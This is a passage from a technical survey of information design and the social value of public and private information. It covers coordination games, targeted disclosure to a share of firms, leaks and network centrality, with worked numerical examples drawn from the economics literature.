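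When r and r* differ, all information still helps if φ is high enough, and all of it harms if φ is low enough. Angeletos and Pavan show that when actions are complements, public information always helps if φ ≥ 0 and r* ≥ r.

### Investment spillovers

In the investment game, disclosing information is better than withholding it, because firms respond too little to the state and put too little weight on what they know in common. Publishing a forecast makes investment more volatile, but the extra volatility is worth having. Private information helps too, because it also makes firms respond more to the state.

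Hellwig considers a variant in which the firms' full-information response is already first-best, so the only inefficiency is that they coordinate too little. Public information still always helps, but private information can do harm when r is between 1/3 and 1/2, because firms rely on it too much and there is no longer any underinvestment for it to correct.

Economists often liken investment spillovers to financial frictions, such as collateral requirements that let firms borrow more when others invest more. The analogy may predict behaviour well without settling the effects on welfare. The case for disclosure relied on U_KK and U_σσ being zero and φ being positive, but Angeletos and Pavan call it an open question whether standard models of financial frictions have these properties.

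### Firms that set prices

Hellwig studies firms that each sell a different product and set their prices before they know the money supply, which determines total spending. A firm wants to charge more when spending is higher and when other firms charge more. Each firm sees a private signal about the money supply, and all firms see the same public signal.

Let ε be the percentage by which a firm's sales fall when it raises its price by one percent relative to the others. Let producing y units require y^δ/δ units of labour, so that costs rise faster when δ is higher. The coordination weight is then r = (ε − 1)(δ − 1)/(1 + εδ − ε), which is 0.5 when ε = 4 and δ = 1.5. The planner prefers a weight r* that satisfies 1 − r* = (1 − r)/ε, so r* = 0.875 in this example. If public and private information are equally precise, firms put a weight of 0.67 on public information when they should put 0.89.

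Buyers move to cheaper products, so when prices differ only because firms guessed differently about the money supply, some firms produce too much and others too little. The loss is proportional to the volatility of output plus ε/(1 − r) times the dispersion of prices. In this example, a unit of price dispersion adds eight times as much to the loss as a unit of output volatility.

| Public precision, including the prior | Private precision | Output volatility | Price dispersion | Total loss |
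|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

Private information harms firms here until it is fairly precise. Firms with private signals of precision 1 lose more than firms with none, and the loss falls back to the level without private signals only at precision 4. A firm that uses its private signal makes the average price harder for other firms to predict, and it ignores this effect on them.

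Public information always helps. In the last two rows, the central bank publishes a signal of precision 1, and the total loss falls from 1 to 0.63 even though output becomes slightly more volatile. A central bank that judged its announcements by output volatility alone would wrongly choose not to publish. Hellwig notes that the traditional loss function, which includes inflation and output but not price dispersion, reproduces Morris and Shin's result in this setting.

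The announcement also speeds up price changes. Building on work by Michael Woodford, Hellwig shows that prices respond slowly to changes in the money supply when firms have different information and want to keep their prices close to each other's. In the third row, prices absorb 67 percent of a change in the money supply without the announcement and 75 percent with it. If firms ignored each other, prices would absorb 80 percent. Roca also found, in a similar model, that public information improves welfare.

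The source of a complementarity doesn't determine its social value. Firms in these models coordinate because they have monopoly power, which is a market failure. Yet they coordinate too little, whereas players in the beauty contest coordinate too much.

### Shocks to markups

The price-setting result holds only if firms should respond to the shock. Angeletos and Pavan construct an example with two shocks, in which the private return to investment is θ1 + θ2 but the social return is only θ1 + (1 − λ)θ2. The first shock could be productivity. The second changes the gap between private and social returns, as a change in firms' markups over cost would. There is no coordination motive in this example, so r and r* are both 0.

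Suppose λ = 0.8. If firms learn that the markup shock θ2 is 1, they invest 1 more, when 0.2 more would be best. The loss is half the squared error, which is 0.32, compared with 0.02 if they hear nothing. News about θ2 is harmful whenever λ is above one half, because φ for that shock is −λ. News about the productivity shock θ1 is always useful, so with λ = 0.8 the central bank should publish what it knows about productivity and withhold what it knows about markups.

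It can do slightly better by announcing a combination of the two shocks. If the shocks are independent and normal with variance 1, Tamura's method from the earlier section gives θ1 + 0.12θ2 as the best announcement. This raises average welfare by 0.512, compared with 0.5 for announcing θ1 alone and 0.2 for announcing both shocks separately. *Optimal Monetary Policy and Transparency under Informational Frictions* similarly finds that a central bank that also controls a monetary instrument should disclose a linear combination of the efficient-output shock and the markup shock.

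Angeletos and Pavan suspect that Hellwig and Roca found transparency beneficial partly because their models assume constant markups. If changes in markups cause most recessions, forecasts that help firms predict recessions may make those recessions worse, an effect we would miss if we looked only at coordination.

### Firms that compete with each other

For an industry association that advises its members, welfare means total profit. The answer then depends on whether firms compete in prices (Bertrand) or quantities (Cournot).

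When many firms compete on price, publishing the forecast is better. In the earlier example of price competition, with costs equal to the square of output, r is 0.6 and r* is 0.88. When demand is strong, a firm loses few customers if all firms raise prices together, but many if it raises its price alone. The resulting uneven sales are expensive because each extra unit costs more to make than the last. A common forecast makes sales more even.

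When firms compete in quantities, r is negative and r* = 2r, so they would like to differ from each other even more than they do. If all firms expand on the same good news, they push the price down. If they act on different information, one firm's high output tends to coincide with another's low output, and the price is steadier. Ui and Yoshizawa give the conditions for a large market:

- If r is at least −0.5, both kinds of information raise profits.
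- If r is between −1 and −0.5, a poor public forecast can reduce profits, but a perfect one is still best.
- If r is below −1, both kinds of information can reduce profits, and silence may beat even a perfect forecast.

These results correct Angeletos and Pavan, who concluded that better private information always raises profits under both forms of competition. Ui and Yoshizawa traced the mistake about quantity competition to a wrong value of φ, which should be r/(1 − 2r). They also showed that under price competition, making private information slightly more precise can reduce profits when that information is poor. In the example above, this happens whenever firms' private signals are less than one eighth as precise as their public information.

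Let r = −3, let the prior and the private signals each have precision 1, and suppose each firm earns (θ − 3K)k − k²/2. If the association stays silent, firms earn on average 0.040 more than they would knowing nothing. If it reveals the state, they earn 0.031 more, so it should stay silent. It should publish only if private signals have a precision below 1/8, because firms then know too little to benefit from having different information.

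The answer changes if the sender also counts the benefit to consumers. Angeletos and Pavan study a competitive economy with the same producers, in which households both make and consume the product. Adding the consumers' benefit of 3K²/2 raises r* from −6 to −3, which equals r, so the economy is efficient. Information now raises welfare by 0.100 if the sender stays silent and by 0.125 if it discloses everything. A government should therefore publish the forecast, although the industry association would prefer to withhold it.

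Whether information raises profits also depends on the number of firms. In Ui and Yoshizawa's model of firms selling an identical product at constant unit cost, both public and private information raise profits when there are two firms. With three, public information can lower profits, and with four or more, private information can too. Both kinds of information raise the total benefit to firms and consumers, whatever the number of firms.

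### Placing a real case

An agency can first ask how receivers would respond if they all knew the state, and whether they would prefer, as a group, to respond more or less strongly. A preference for a stronger response favours disclosure. If they would prefer a response less than half as strong, silence is likely to be better, whatever the coordination motive.

The agency can estimate r* by comparing the group's losses from two mistakes. In the first, every firm invests one unit too much. In the second, half the firms invest one unit too much and the other half one unit too little. The first loss divided by the second is 1 − r*. The agency can estimate r by asking how much more one firm would invest if all the others invested one unit more and demand had not changed. Coordination can make public information harmful only if the loss ratio is more than twice 1 − r. In the investment game at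 r = 0.3, the loss ratio is 0.4 and twice 1 − r is 1.4, so the agency could be quite wrong about both r and the ratio and still be right to publish.

The beauty contest model fits well when receivers compete over a fixed prize. Fund managers whose bonuses depend on their rank may each want to stay near the others, but the bonus pool doesn't grow when they succeed. Most suppliers and customers don't compete this way, because when one expands successfully, it brings business to others.

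If the sender's aim isn't the receivers' welfare, r* for the receivers no longer determines whether to withhold information. Ui and Yoshizawa's conditions still apply to any aim of the form ζ × dispersion + η × volatility, where volatility again means all variation in the average action, including the part that follows the state. Let q = (1 − r)ζ/η.

| Sender's values | More public precision | More private precision | Best public disclosure |
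|---|---|---|---|
| ζ ≥ 0, η > 0, q up to 1.5 | Always helps | Always helps | Everything |
| ζ > 0, η > 0, q from 1.5 to 2 | Can hurt | Always helps | Everything |
| ζ > 0, η > 0, q above 2 | Can hurt | Can hurt | Everything if private signals are poor, otherwise nothing |
| ζ > 0, η ≤ 0 | Always hurts | Can hurt | Nothing |
| ζ < 0, η ≥ 0 | Always helps | Can hurt | Everything |
| ζ ≤ 0, η < 0 | Hurts, unless q is above 1.5 and private signals are good | Hurts, unless q is above 2 and private signals are good | Nothing, or a noisy forecast if q is above 1.5 and private signals are good |

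In the earlier example, the agency wants investment to equal the state and firms follow the additive form, so ζ = 1 and η = 1 − 2r. When firms had no order books, the agency did best to publish at any r below 0.5. At r = 0.4, q is 3, so the best policy now depends on what firms know. Full disclosure makes them invest 1.67θ, for an average squared gap of 0.44. If the prior has precision 1 and order books have precision 4, silence leaves a gap of 0.38, because uncertainty restrains the firms' response and their individual errors average out across firms. With this r and prior, the agency should stay silent if order books have a precision above 1.67. If their precision is lower, it should reveal the state.

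## Consider telling only some receivers, or telling each something different

So far the agency has told every firm the same thing. It could also send its forecast to only some firms, or give each firm a different version. The number of possible disclosure rules is then enormous, because with a thousand firms the agency can make a thousand messages depend on demand, and on each other, in any way it likes. But when the firms are identical, the agency only has to decide how many of them to tell under the best rule.

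### Recommendations that receivers will follow

A firm that gets a message works out how much to invest. The agency could do this calculation itself and send only the answer, such as "invest 3". The firm would still invest 3, because 3 was its best response to every message that led to that answer. Bergemann and Morris used this idea to simplify the design problem. The sender only needs to consider recommendations that each receiver wants to follow. This requirement is called the obedience condition.

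In the additive form, a firm obeys if the recommended investment equals the state it expects plus r times the average investment it expects, given the recommendation. Multiplying both sides by the recommendation and averaging over all cases gives

variance of a firm's action = covariance with the state + r × covariance with another firm's action

Suppose r = 0.5 and the agency wants every firm to invest exactly θ. The variance and both covariances would then be 1, but the right-hand side would be 1.5, so the firms won't obey because, as before, each wants to invest more than θ when the others invest θ. If the agency recommends 2θ, the equation becomes 4 = 2 + 0.5 × 4 and the firms obey, but this is the same as full disclosure.

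The variances and covariances must also be statistically possible, since no two quantities can have a correlation above 1. Miyashita and Ui prove that when the state is normally distributed, any pattern that meets both requirements arises under some disclosure rule. The agency can therefore choose variances and covariances directly and work out the messages afterwards.

### Telling a share of the firms everything

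Take a large population of identical firms that follow the additive form and have no order books. The sender's payoff is

u × covariance between different firms' actions + v × variance of each firm's action + w × covariance of actions with the state

The earlier test for public announcements combined the first two terms, because firms that read the same signal act alike. Under targeted disclosure, the agency tells a share m of firms the whole state and the rest nothing, so the terms differ.

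1. An uninformed firm expects demand to be normal and invests 0.
2. If each informed firm invests a, average investment is ma. An informed firm's best response is therefore a = θ + rma, which gives a = θ/(1 − rm).
3. Averaged over all firms, the variance of an action is m/(1 − rm)² and its covariance with the state is m/(1 − rm). The covariance between two firms picked at random is m²/(1 − rm)².
4. The sender's payoff is therefore

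[(v + w)m − (rw − u)m²] / (1 − rm)²

The multiplier is now 1/(1 − rm), so the agency can lower it by informing fewer firms. Adding noise to a public forecast could not lower it. With r = 0.75, the multiplier is 4 if every firm knows the state but 1.6 if half of them do.

To find the best share, write A for v + w and B for rw − u. A is what the sender gains by informing one firm when nobody else knows anything. Differentiating the payoff shows that it rises with m when A − (2B − rA)m is positive and falls when it is negative. This gives three cases:

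- **Partial disclosure** is best if A > 0 and B > (1 + r)A/2. The payoff rises at first and starts to fall before everyone is informed, and the best share is m = A/(2B − rA).
- **Full disclosure** is best if A > 0 and B is at or below (1 + r)A/2, or if A ≤ 0 and B ≤ A.
- **Silence** is best if A ≤ 0 and A ≤ B.

(Miyashita and Ui's discussion of their diagram gives the dividing slope as (1 − r)/2, but their formal conditions have (1 + r)/2, which is correct.)

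If the agency wants to minimise the squared gap between each firm's investment and the state, then u = 0, v = −1 and w = 2, so A = 1 and B = 2r. Full disclosure is best up to r = 1/3. For larger r, the agency should inform a share 1/(3r) of the firms.

| r | Best share to inform | Loss | Lowest loss with a public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
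| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 1 |

In the last four rows, informed firms always invest 1.5θ. They overshoot by half the state, for a loss of 0.25 each, while uninformed firms miss by the whole state, for a loss of 1 each. At r = 0.5, the average loss is 2/3 × 0.25 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.5.

An agency that cares only about average investment can do better still. If its loss is the squared gap between the average and the state, then u = −1, v = 0 and w = 2, and the best share of firms to inform is 1/(1 + r). At r = 0.75, the four sevenths of firms that are informed invest 1.75θ and the rest invest 0, so the average is exactly θ and the loss is 0. This loss suits an agency worried about the building trade's total workload, while the loss in the table suits one that also worries about each firm's mistakes.

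Selective disclosure is also safer when the agency is unsure of r, because the multiplier cannot exceed 1/(1 − m) as long as r is below 1. If the agency informs two thirds of the firms because it believes r is 0.5, but r is really 0.75, its loss is 1. That is the same as under silence, while full disclosure would have produced a loss of 9. For the earlier agency that thought r equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, telling 65 percent of the firms reduces the expected loss from 1 under silence to about 0.5.

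### When total silence is still best

Let r = 0.5, u = 0, v = −1.5 and w = 1, so A = −0.5 and B = 0.5. The sender dislikes variation in each firm's investment more than it values the match with demand. Its payoff is 0 if it stays silent, −0.67 if it informs half the firms and −4 if it informs them all, so it should tell nobody.

The sender would stay silent even if r were 0, because informing a single isolated firm makes the sender 0.5 worse off. A sender who would gain from informing one isolated firm can always do better than silence by informing some share of firms. If the earlier threshold for public announcements implies silence, such a sender should first check whether it can inform only some firms.

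A negative A can also lead to full disclosure. If u = 1.5, with v = −1.5, w = 1 and r = 0.5 still, the sender values the match with demand and dislikes disagreement between firms. Informing a tenth of the firms gives a payoff of −0.04, informing half gives 0, and informing all gives 2. For this sender, a small trial release would be worse than either silence or full publication.

### Why no cleverer rule does better

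Miyashita and Ui prove that targeted disclosure with the best share does at least as well as any other signal structure, for any distribution of the state with finite variance. A short version of the argument uses only two numbers. Let S be the covariance of average investment with the state, and let C be the variance of average investment, which is also the covariance between the investments of two firms picked at random.

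Obedience makes the average variance of a firm's investment equal to S + rC, so the sender's payoff is (v + w)S + (u + rv)C, which is linear in S and C. C must be at least S², because the correlation between average investment and the state can't exceed 1. Since an average varies no more than the individual actions in it, C also can't exceed S + rC, and so is at most S/(1 − r).

On a graph of C against S, the possible pairs lie between the curve C = S² and the straight line joining its ends at S = 0 and S = 1/(1 − r). A linear payoff always reaches its maximum over this region on the curve. Targeted disclosure covers the whole curve as m goes from 0 to 1, while public announcements lie on the line. With r = 0.5, a public announcement that reveals half the variance and a private briefing for two thirds of the firms both give S = 1, but C is 2 with the announcement and 1 with the briefing.

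Smolin and Yamashita (2026), in *Information Design in Smooth Games*, reach a similar result for a finite number of players by a method they call dual certification. They imagine a controller who sees the state and chooses every player's action directly. The controller gets the designer's payoff minus a penalty that averages zero whenever players are obedient. The controller's highest expected payoff is therefore an upper limit on what the designer can achieve with information. A disclosure rule that reaches this limit must be optimal, and the penalty scheme certifies its optimality.

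The method takes four steps in the squared-gap example. Let a be one firm's investment and K the average.

1. A firm wants to raise its investment by θ + rK − a. Obedience makes this zero on average for each recommendation, so a(θ + rK − a) also averages zero.
2. Adding that product to the squared gap (a − θ)² leaves the average loss unchanged. The a² terms cancel, and averaging over firms leaves θ² − θK + rK².
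3. Even a controller free to choose K can't get this below θ²(1 − 1/(4r)), which it reaches at K = θ/(2r).
4. The agency's loss therefore can't be below 1 − 1/(4r), which is 0.5 at r = 0.5 and 0.67 at r = 0.75. Informing a share 1/(3r) of the firms makes K equal θ/(2r), so it reaches the limit.

Below r = 1/3 the required share would exceed 1, and a different penalty certifies full disclosure.

Smolin and Yamashita show that the same number of informed players is optimal under every prior, so the agency needs to know r but not the odds of a boom. Their version includes the player's own action in the average, and in the squared-gap example it is best to inform N/(3r) of the N firms. At r = 0.5, that is two-thirds of the firms. If the formula doesn't give a whole number, rounding up comes close to the best payoff when there are many firms.

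### Informing a few competitors

Selective disclosure also helps receivers whose actions are substitutes. In Smolin and Yamashita's venture-capital example, N investors decide how much to put into a project of unknown quality, and the return per unit falls as total investment rises. The designer wants to maximize total profit, which requires total investment to rise by half a unit for each unit of quality (measured on a suitable scale). If ten investors all know the quality, total investment rises by 0.91 units instead, because each investor ignores how much its investment lowers the others' returns.

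If only one investor knows the quality, the others invest a fixed amount and the informed one adjusts by half a unit. Telling only one investor is therefore the best policy, however many there are. With ten investors, it raises total profit by 0.25 times the variance of quality, compared with 0.08 times under full disclosure. Smolin and Yamashita see a parallel in firms that let a few venture capitalists learn far more than other potential investors, though they say the practice could have other explanations.

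The industry association from the previous section is in a similar position. Its members compete in quantities with r = −3. If they have no information of their own, telling everyone the state raises average profit by 0.031, but telling only a third of them raises it by 0.042.

### Giving each firm its own noisy version

Some agencies can't openly favour two thirds of an industry. Miyashita and Ui show that if the state is normally distributed, the agency can get the same payoff by treating every firm alike. It sends each firm the state plus an independent error with variance (1 − m)/m. Each signal then explains a share m of the state's variance, so every firm learns part of the truth, instead of some firms learning all of it.

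At r = 0.5 the best m is 2/3, so the error has variance 0.5. A firm that reads x expects both θ and average investment to be 2x/3, so it invests 2x/3 + 0.5 × 2x/3 = x. The errors cancel across many firms, so average investment equals θ, just as it does when two thirds of the firms know the state. Each firm's investment differs from θ by its own error, so the loss is again 0.5.

Independent errors don't cancel when there are only a few firms. Smolin and Yamashita solve this by correlating the errors so that they add up to zero, a method they call Gaussian coupling. With two firms, the agency adds an error to one firm's signal and subtracts the same error from the other's.

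Targeted disclosure spreads profits less evenly than noisy private signals do. In the investment game at r = 0.5, targeted disclosure earns an informed firm 1.125 more on average than it would earn if no firm were informed, and earns an uninformed firm nothing extra. With noisy private signals, every firm earns 0.75 more. The agency can make targeted disclosure fairer by dividing the firms into three equal groups, picking two at random and telling those groups the state. Every firm then has the same chance of being told, though a third of them still earn nothing extra.

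### When receivers talk to each other

Leaks also reveal less when firms receive noisy private signals. If only some firms are told the state, an uninformed firm can learn it from one conversation with an informed firm, but no finite number of noisy signals reveals it completely.

Suppose that before investing, every firm shares its information with one other firm, picked at random, and that all firms expect this. Let r = 0.5. If the agency tells two thirds of the firms the state, eight ninths of all firms know it after sharing, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.68. If the agency instead sends noisy private signals, each firm ends up with two, which together explain 80 percent of the variance in the state, and the loss rises only to 0.56. An agency that foresees this sharing can bring the loss back to 0.5 by telling 42 percent of the firms the state or, if it sends noisy signals, by doubling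 the variance of each signal's error.

Relying on the informed firms to keep quiet would be a mistake. In the investment game, an informed firm's average gain rises from 1.125 to 2 if every other firm also learns the state. A firm that knows demand will be high wants its customers and suppliers to know too. If it says nothing and they know it is informed, they may conclude that the news is bad.

Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, measure how much leaks can reduce a sender's payoff in the worst case. Each receiver makes a yes-or-no choice, and the sender wants those it has persuaded to say yes to keep doing so even after seeing up to k messages meant for others. If each extra yes is worth more to the sender when more people have already said yes, the ratio between the sender's payoff from private messages without leaks and its payoff from a scheme that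 withstands k leaks can double each time k rises by one. In some cases, a number of leaks on the order of log n, where n is the number of receivers, makes private messages no better than a public one. That is roughly ten leaks for a thousand receivers. The loss grows more slowly if each extra yes is worth less than the one before, or if leaks happen at random in certain patterns. Receivers in this model don't care what the others do, so the numbers don't carry over to firms that invest together, but the results are a reason to avoid schemes that fail after a handful of conversations.

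### Publishing a noisy forecast to part of the audience

The firms in these examples knew only what the agency told them. *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2006; published in the *Economic Journal* in 2008) studies partial publication in Morris and Shin's beauty contest. Every receiver has a private signal of precision p_x, and a share m also see the central bank's forecast, which has precision p_y. The prior is flat.

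A receiver who sees the forecast knows that only some of the others have seen it, so it is a weaker guide to what they will do. Its weight in the receiver's action falls from p_y/(p_y + (1 − r)p_x) to

p_y / (p_y + (1 − rm)p_x)

Limiting the audience therefore has the same effect on this weight as reducing r to rm. The gain over silence is proportional to (m − 2sm²)/(1 − sm)², where s = r × p_x/(p_x + p_y). This is the gain in the squared-gap example with s in place of r, so the best share to inform is 1/(3s) instead of 1/(3r). That equals (p_x + p_y)/(3rp_x), and if it exceeds 1, it is best to inform everyone. A more precise forecast lowers s, so more receivers should see it.

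The next table uses r = 0.75 and p_x = 1, as in the earlier beauty contest table. Silence gives a loss of 1 in every row.

| p_y | Loss if everyone sees the forecast | Best share | Loss at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 1.25 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |

Partial publication is always better than silence, even for forecasts that would do harm if everyone saw them. Cornand and Heinemann also prove that the bank should use the highest precision it can achieve once it has chosen the best share. But the gain from partial publication is small at both ends of the table, because a very poor forecast doesn't help its few readers much and a good one does nearly as well when everybody reads it. The bank should publish to everyone if the forecast is at least 3r − 1 times as precise as a private signal, so a forecast twice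 as precise should go to everyone whatever r is.

In *Can central banks talk too much*, Cornand and Heinemann list ways a central bank can limit its audience. It can give information to selected newspapers, speak to a small group without publishing the text, release data at irregular times or charge for it. They concede the main objection, that an independent central bank in a democracy has to be accountable and so can't keep most important information from part of the public. A private trade body is freer to inform only some people.

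Leaks are less of a threat in the beauty contest than in the investment game, because a receiver who passes on the forecast gives up an advantage over its rivals. In Cornand and Heinemann's simulations, no receiver wants to pass the forecast on to everyone. A receiver can gain from spreading it somewhat beyond the best share of receivers only if private signals are more precise than the forecast, the coordination motive is strong, and the receiver's own signal is far from the forecast.

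Newspapers and market prices can spread a forecast to receivers who weren't given it. *Optimal Public Information Dissemination* (Hüning and Meub, 2016) adds a second period in which the uninformed receivers see a noisy version of the forecast before acting. The informed receivers foresee this and rely on the forecast more, because it now also helps them predict what the others will do. The best share of receivers to inform is therefore considerably lower than in the one-period model.

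### When the sender needs to learn from receivers first

Under complementarity, firms in the investment game with a common state do best when they all know everything. Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel (2026), in *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination*, find that this no longer holds when each firm also has private circumstances. They study a platform that observes a common state ω, asks each firm about its circumstances, and sells each one a recommended action. They consider only recommendations that are jointly normally distributed with the state and the firms' circumstances.

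Suppose two firms compete on price. Firm 1's best price is ω + θ1 + r × firm 2's price, and firm 2's is ω + θ2 + r × firm 1's price, where θ1 and θ2 are the strength of demand for each firm's own product. In this example, r = 0.5, and ω, θ1 and θ2 are independent with variance 1. The second row of this table gives the solution for the firms' best design.

| What firm 1 learns | Response to ω | Response to θ1 | Response to θ2 | Variance of its price | Correlation between the two prices |
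|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 6.22 | 0.93 |
| Its own θ1 and a recommended price | 1.91 | 1.41 | 0.81 | 6.27 | 0.94 |

The recommended price combines common demand with the rival's demand, so firm 1 can't tell which has changed. It responds more to its rival's demand, and less to common demand, than it would if it saw the two separately. The prices then move together more closely, which raises both firms' profits. In this model, the part of profit that information can change is half the variance of the firm's price, so here the firms gain less than 1 percent from the withholding.

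The platform also needs firms to report their demand honestly. A firm earns more when its rival charges more, so it would like to overstate its own demand to make the platform recommend a higher price to the rival. Obedience alone doesn't prevent this, because a firm that overstates its demand by 1 can charge 1 less than the platform recommends. To deter this double deviation, the platform charges a fee that depends on the report. If it can't vary the fee with the report, it can only give firms information about the common state, because no firm's report may affect what another firm does.

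Bonatti and colleagues give RealPage, which sells rent recommendations to landlords, as an example of such a platform. The US Department of Justice has brought an antitrust case against it. In their model of price competition, the best design for consumers discloses nothing about common demand or about rivals. The platform's owners therefore can't defend a partly revealing design on the grounds that it withholds some information from the firms, because the firms profit from that withholding.

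## Check whether some receivers influence others more

The formulas so far assume that every firm responds to the same industry average. Most firms pay more attention to a few others. A parts maker, for example, may watch the one car company it supplies. When ties are uneven, firms react differently to the same forecast, and the forecast may help some of them and hurt others.

### How position in a network affects the reaction

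An adjacency matrix records the ties, with a row and a column for each firm. The entry in row i and column j measures how strongly firm j's action affects firm i. In Miyashita and Ui's investment game, the entry is 1 if the two firms are linked and 0 if not. As before, each firm's best investment is the expected state plus β times the total investment it expects from the firms it is linked to.

In a star of three firms, an assembler is linked to two suppliers that are not linked to each other. The assembler's row is 0, 1, 1 and each supplier's row is 1, 0, 0. If β = 0.5 and a public forecast leads everyone to expect θ = 1, the assembler, as the central firm, reacts most. It invests 4, while each supplier invests 3. Each investment is a best response to the others, because 1 + 0.5 × (3 + 3) = 4 and 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

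The numbers 4 and 3 are the firms' Katz–Bonacich centralities. A firm's centrality is the total weight of all routes that start at the firm and follow links, including routes that double back. A route's weight is β raised to its number of steps. The assembler has one route of no steps, two of one step, two of two steps (out to either supplier and back), four of three steps, and so on. Its centrality is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + ... = 4. For a supplier, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + ... = 3.

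Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, prove that equilibrium actions are proportional to this measure. The reaction is finite if β times the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is below 1. This condition replaces r < 1. For the three-firm star, β must be below 0.71.

Ballester and colleagues also calculate how much total activity falls when a planner removes one player. An agency can use this to decide whom to leave out of a briefing. A firm that hears nothing invests the normal amount, and if the others know this, they react as if it were not in the network. Leaving out a supplier cuts the total reaction from 10 to 4, and leaving out the assembler cuts it to 2. The player whose removal matters most isn't always the one who reacts most, so the agency should do the calculation for each firm.

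### When variance is a benefit

In the investment game, a firm's best investment, a, equals the return it expects on each unit. Investing a costs a²/2, so the firm's expected payoff, given what it knows, is a × a − a²/2 = a²/2. Since average investment is 0, the firm's average payoff is half the variance of its investment, and the firms' total welfare is half the sum of these variances.

In the star, full disclosure makes the variances 16, 9 and 9, so the firms gain a total of 17 over silence. If an agency wanted to help these firms, staying silent to keep investment steady would be the worst policy for them.

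To find the best policy for any network, Miyashita and Ui write the problem as a semidefinite program. The sender chooses a matrix of the variances and covariances of all the actions and states to maximize a linear function of its entries, here the total variance of actions. The matrix must satisfy the obedience condition for each firm. It must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the actions and states has a negative variance. Standard software can solve such problems even when the network is too irregular for a formula.

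For complements with a common state, a short argument shows that full disclosure is best:

1. Obedience makes the variance of a firm's action equal to its covariance with the state plus β times its covariances with the actions of linked firms.
2. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Dividing by the firm's own standard deviation shows that it is at most 1 + β × the sum of the linked firms' standard deviations.
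3. Centralities satisfy the same relation with "equals" in place of "at most", so no firm's standard deviation can exceed its centrality.
4. Full disclosure brings every firm up to this limit at once.

Each firm therefore does best under full disclosure, no matter how uneven the network is. Miyashita and Ui prove that full disclosure maximizes total welfare when all firms have interchangeable positions, and they find the same result in simulations of a star network with four firms.

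### Why strong substitutes change the answer

If two rivals have β = −0.5 and both know the state, each invests 0.67θ and the variances of their investments sum to 0.89. If only one knows it, that firm invests θ and the sum is 1, so full disclosure is no longer best. The sender can reach the same sum while treating the firms alike by sending them messages with opposite errors of variance 1, as in Gaussian coupling. Each message explains half the variance of the state, and the two together reveal it completely.

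Miyashita and Ui find that the point at which full disclosure stops being best depends on the shape of the network. This point can be expressed as a value of β times the number of links each firm has. In a ring with an even number of firms, full disclosure is best only if this product is at least −1/3. In a network of ten firms all linked to each other, full disclosure is best even when the product is as low as −0.82. At −0.6, each firm in the ring should get a message that explains a third of the state's variance, while each firm in the fully connected network should learn everything.

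The difference arises because the sender can give every pair of neighbours in the ring opposite errors, which keeps rivals from expanding together. This is impossible when all ten firms are rivals of each other. Miyashita and Ui connect this difference to the chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to give every pair of linked firms different colours. This number is two for the ring and ten for the fully connected network.

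In a star network, stronger substitution can make full disclosure best again. With three firms and β = −0.3, all three firms' investments move in the same direction, and full disclosure is not best. At β = −0.65, suppliers who know the state invest 2.26θ and the assembler invests −1.94θ. Good news then makes the assembler cut back, which relieves the congestion without withholding information.

### How far the case for disclosure extends

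The result for complements requires a common state. Suppose two linked firms have independent levels of demand, θ1 and θ2, which neither firm knows, and β = 0.5. If both firms learn both levels, the variance of each firm's investment is 2.22. The sender can raise this to 2.39 by telling firm 1 only the value of 1.28θ1 + 0.87θ2 and firm 2 only the value of 1.28θ2 + 0.87θ1. Miyashita and Ui show that when the states are not perfectly correlated, full disclosure is best only if β is zero.

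The result also depends on which effects the sender includes in its objective. The earlier threshold for harm to workers applies in every network, so silence is best if each unit of variance in a firm's investment harms workers by more than 0.5.

An agency can also change firms' incentives directly. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) studies a planner who does this in a similar game. Under complementarity, the best intervention leans towards the pattern in which linked firms move together most strongly. In the three-firm star, the assembler moves 1.41 times as much as each supplier in that pattern.

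### When public news hurts people at the edge

Disclosure looks less attractive in a beauty contest on a network. Murayama (2020), in *Social Value of Information in Networked Economies*, finds that public information can hurt less central people while helping more central ones. Murayama's later paper, *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, gives exact conditions.

Each person's loss is a weighted sum of the squared distances from their action to the state and to each neighbour's action, with weights that add up to 1. Total welfare counts both kinds of loss in full, so it doesn't include the zero-sum race in Morris and Shin's version. The prior is flat, and everyone has a private signal and sees one noisy public forecast. The weight a person puts on the forecast is the forecast's Bayesian weight times the person's centrality. Centrality here counts routes through the network, discounted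 at each step according to the strength of the tie and the private signal's share of total precision.

In the paper's example, Bob and Carol each put weight 0.95 on matching the other. Ann puts 0.2 on matching Bob and 0.8 on the state, and nobody tries to match Ann. If private signals have precision 1 and the forecast has precision 1/19, the forecast's Bayesian weight is 0.05.

| | Centrality | Weight on the forecast | Squared gap from the state, without and with the forecast | Change in payoff |
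|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2.9 | 0.15 | 1 and 1.14 | −0.41 |
| Bob | 10.3 | 0.51 | 1 and 5.23 | +1.24 |
| Carol | 10.3 | 0.51 | 1 and 5.23 | +1.24 |

Ann loses because Bob and Carol see the same forecast. They follow it, even though it is poor, because it helps them match each other, and they gain from it. Ann then has to choose between sharing Bob's error and letting her action differ more from his. If Carol instead saw a separate signal of the same precision, all three would know as much about the state as before, but Bob would have little reason to rely on the forecast, and Ann would gain 0.08 instead of losing 0.41.

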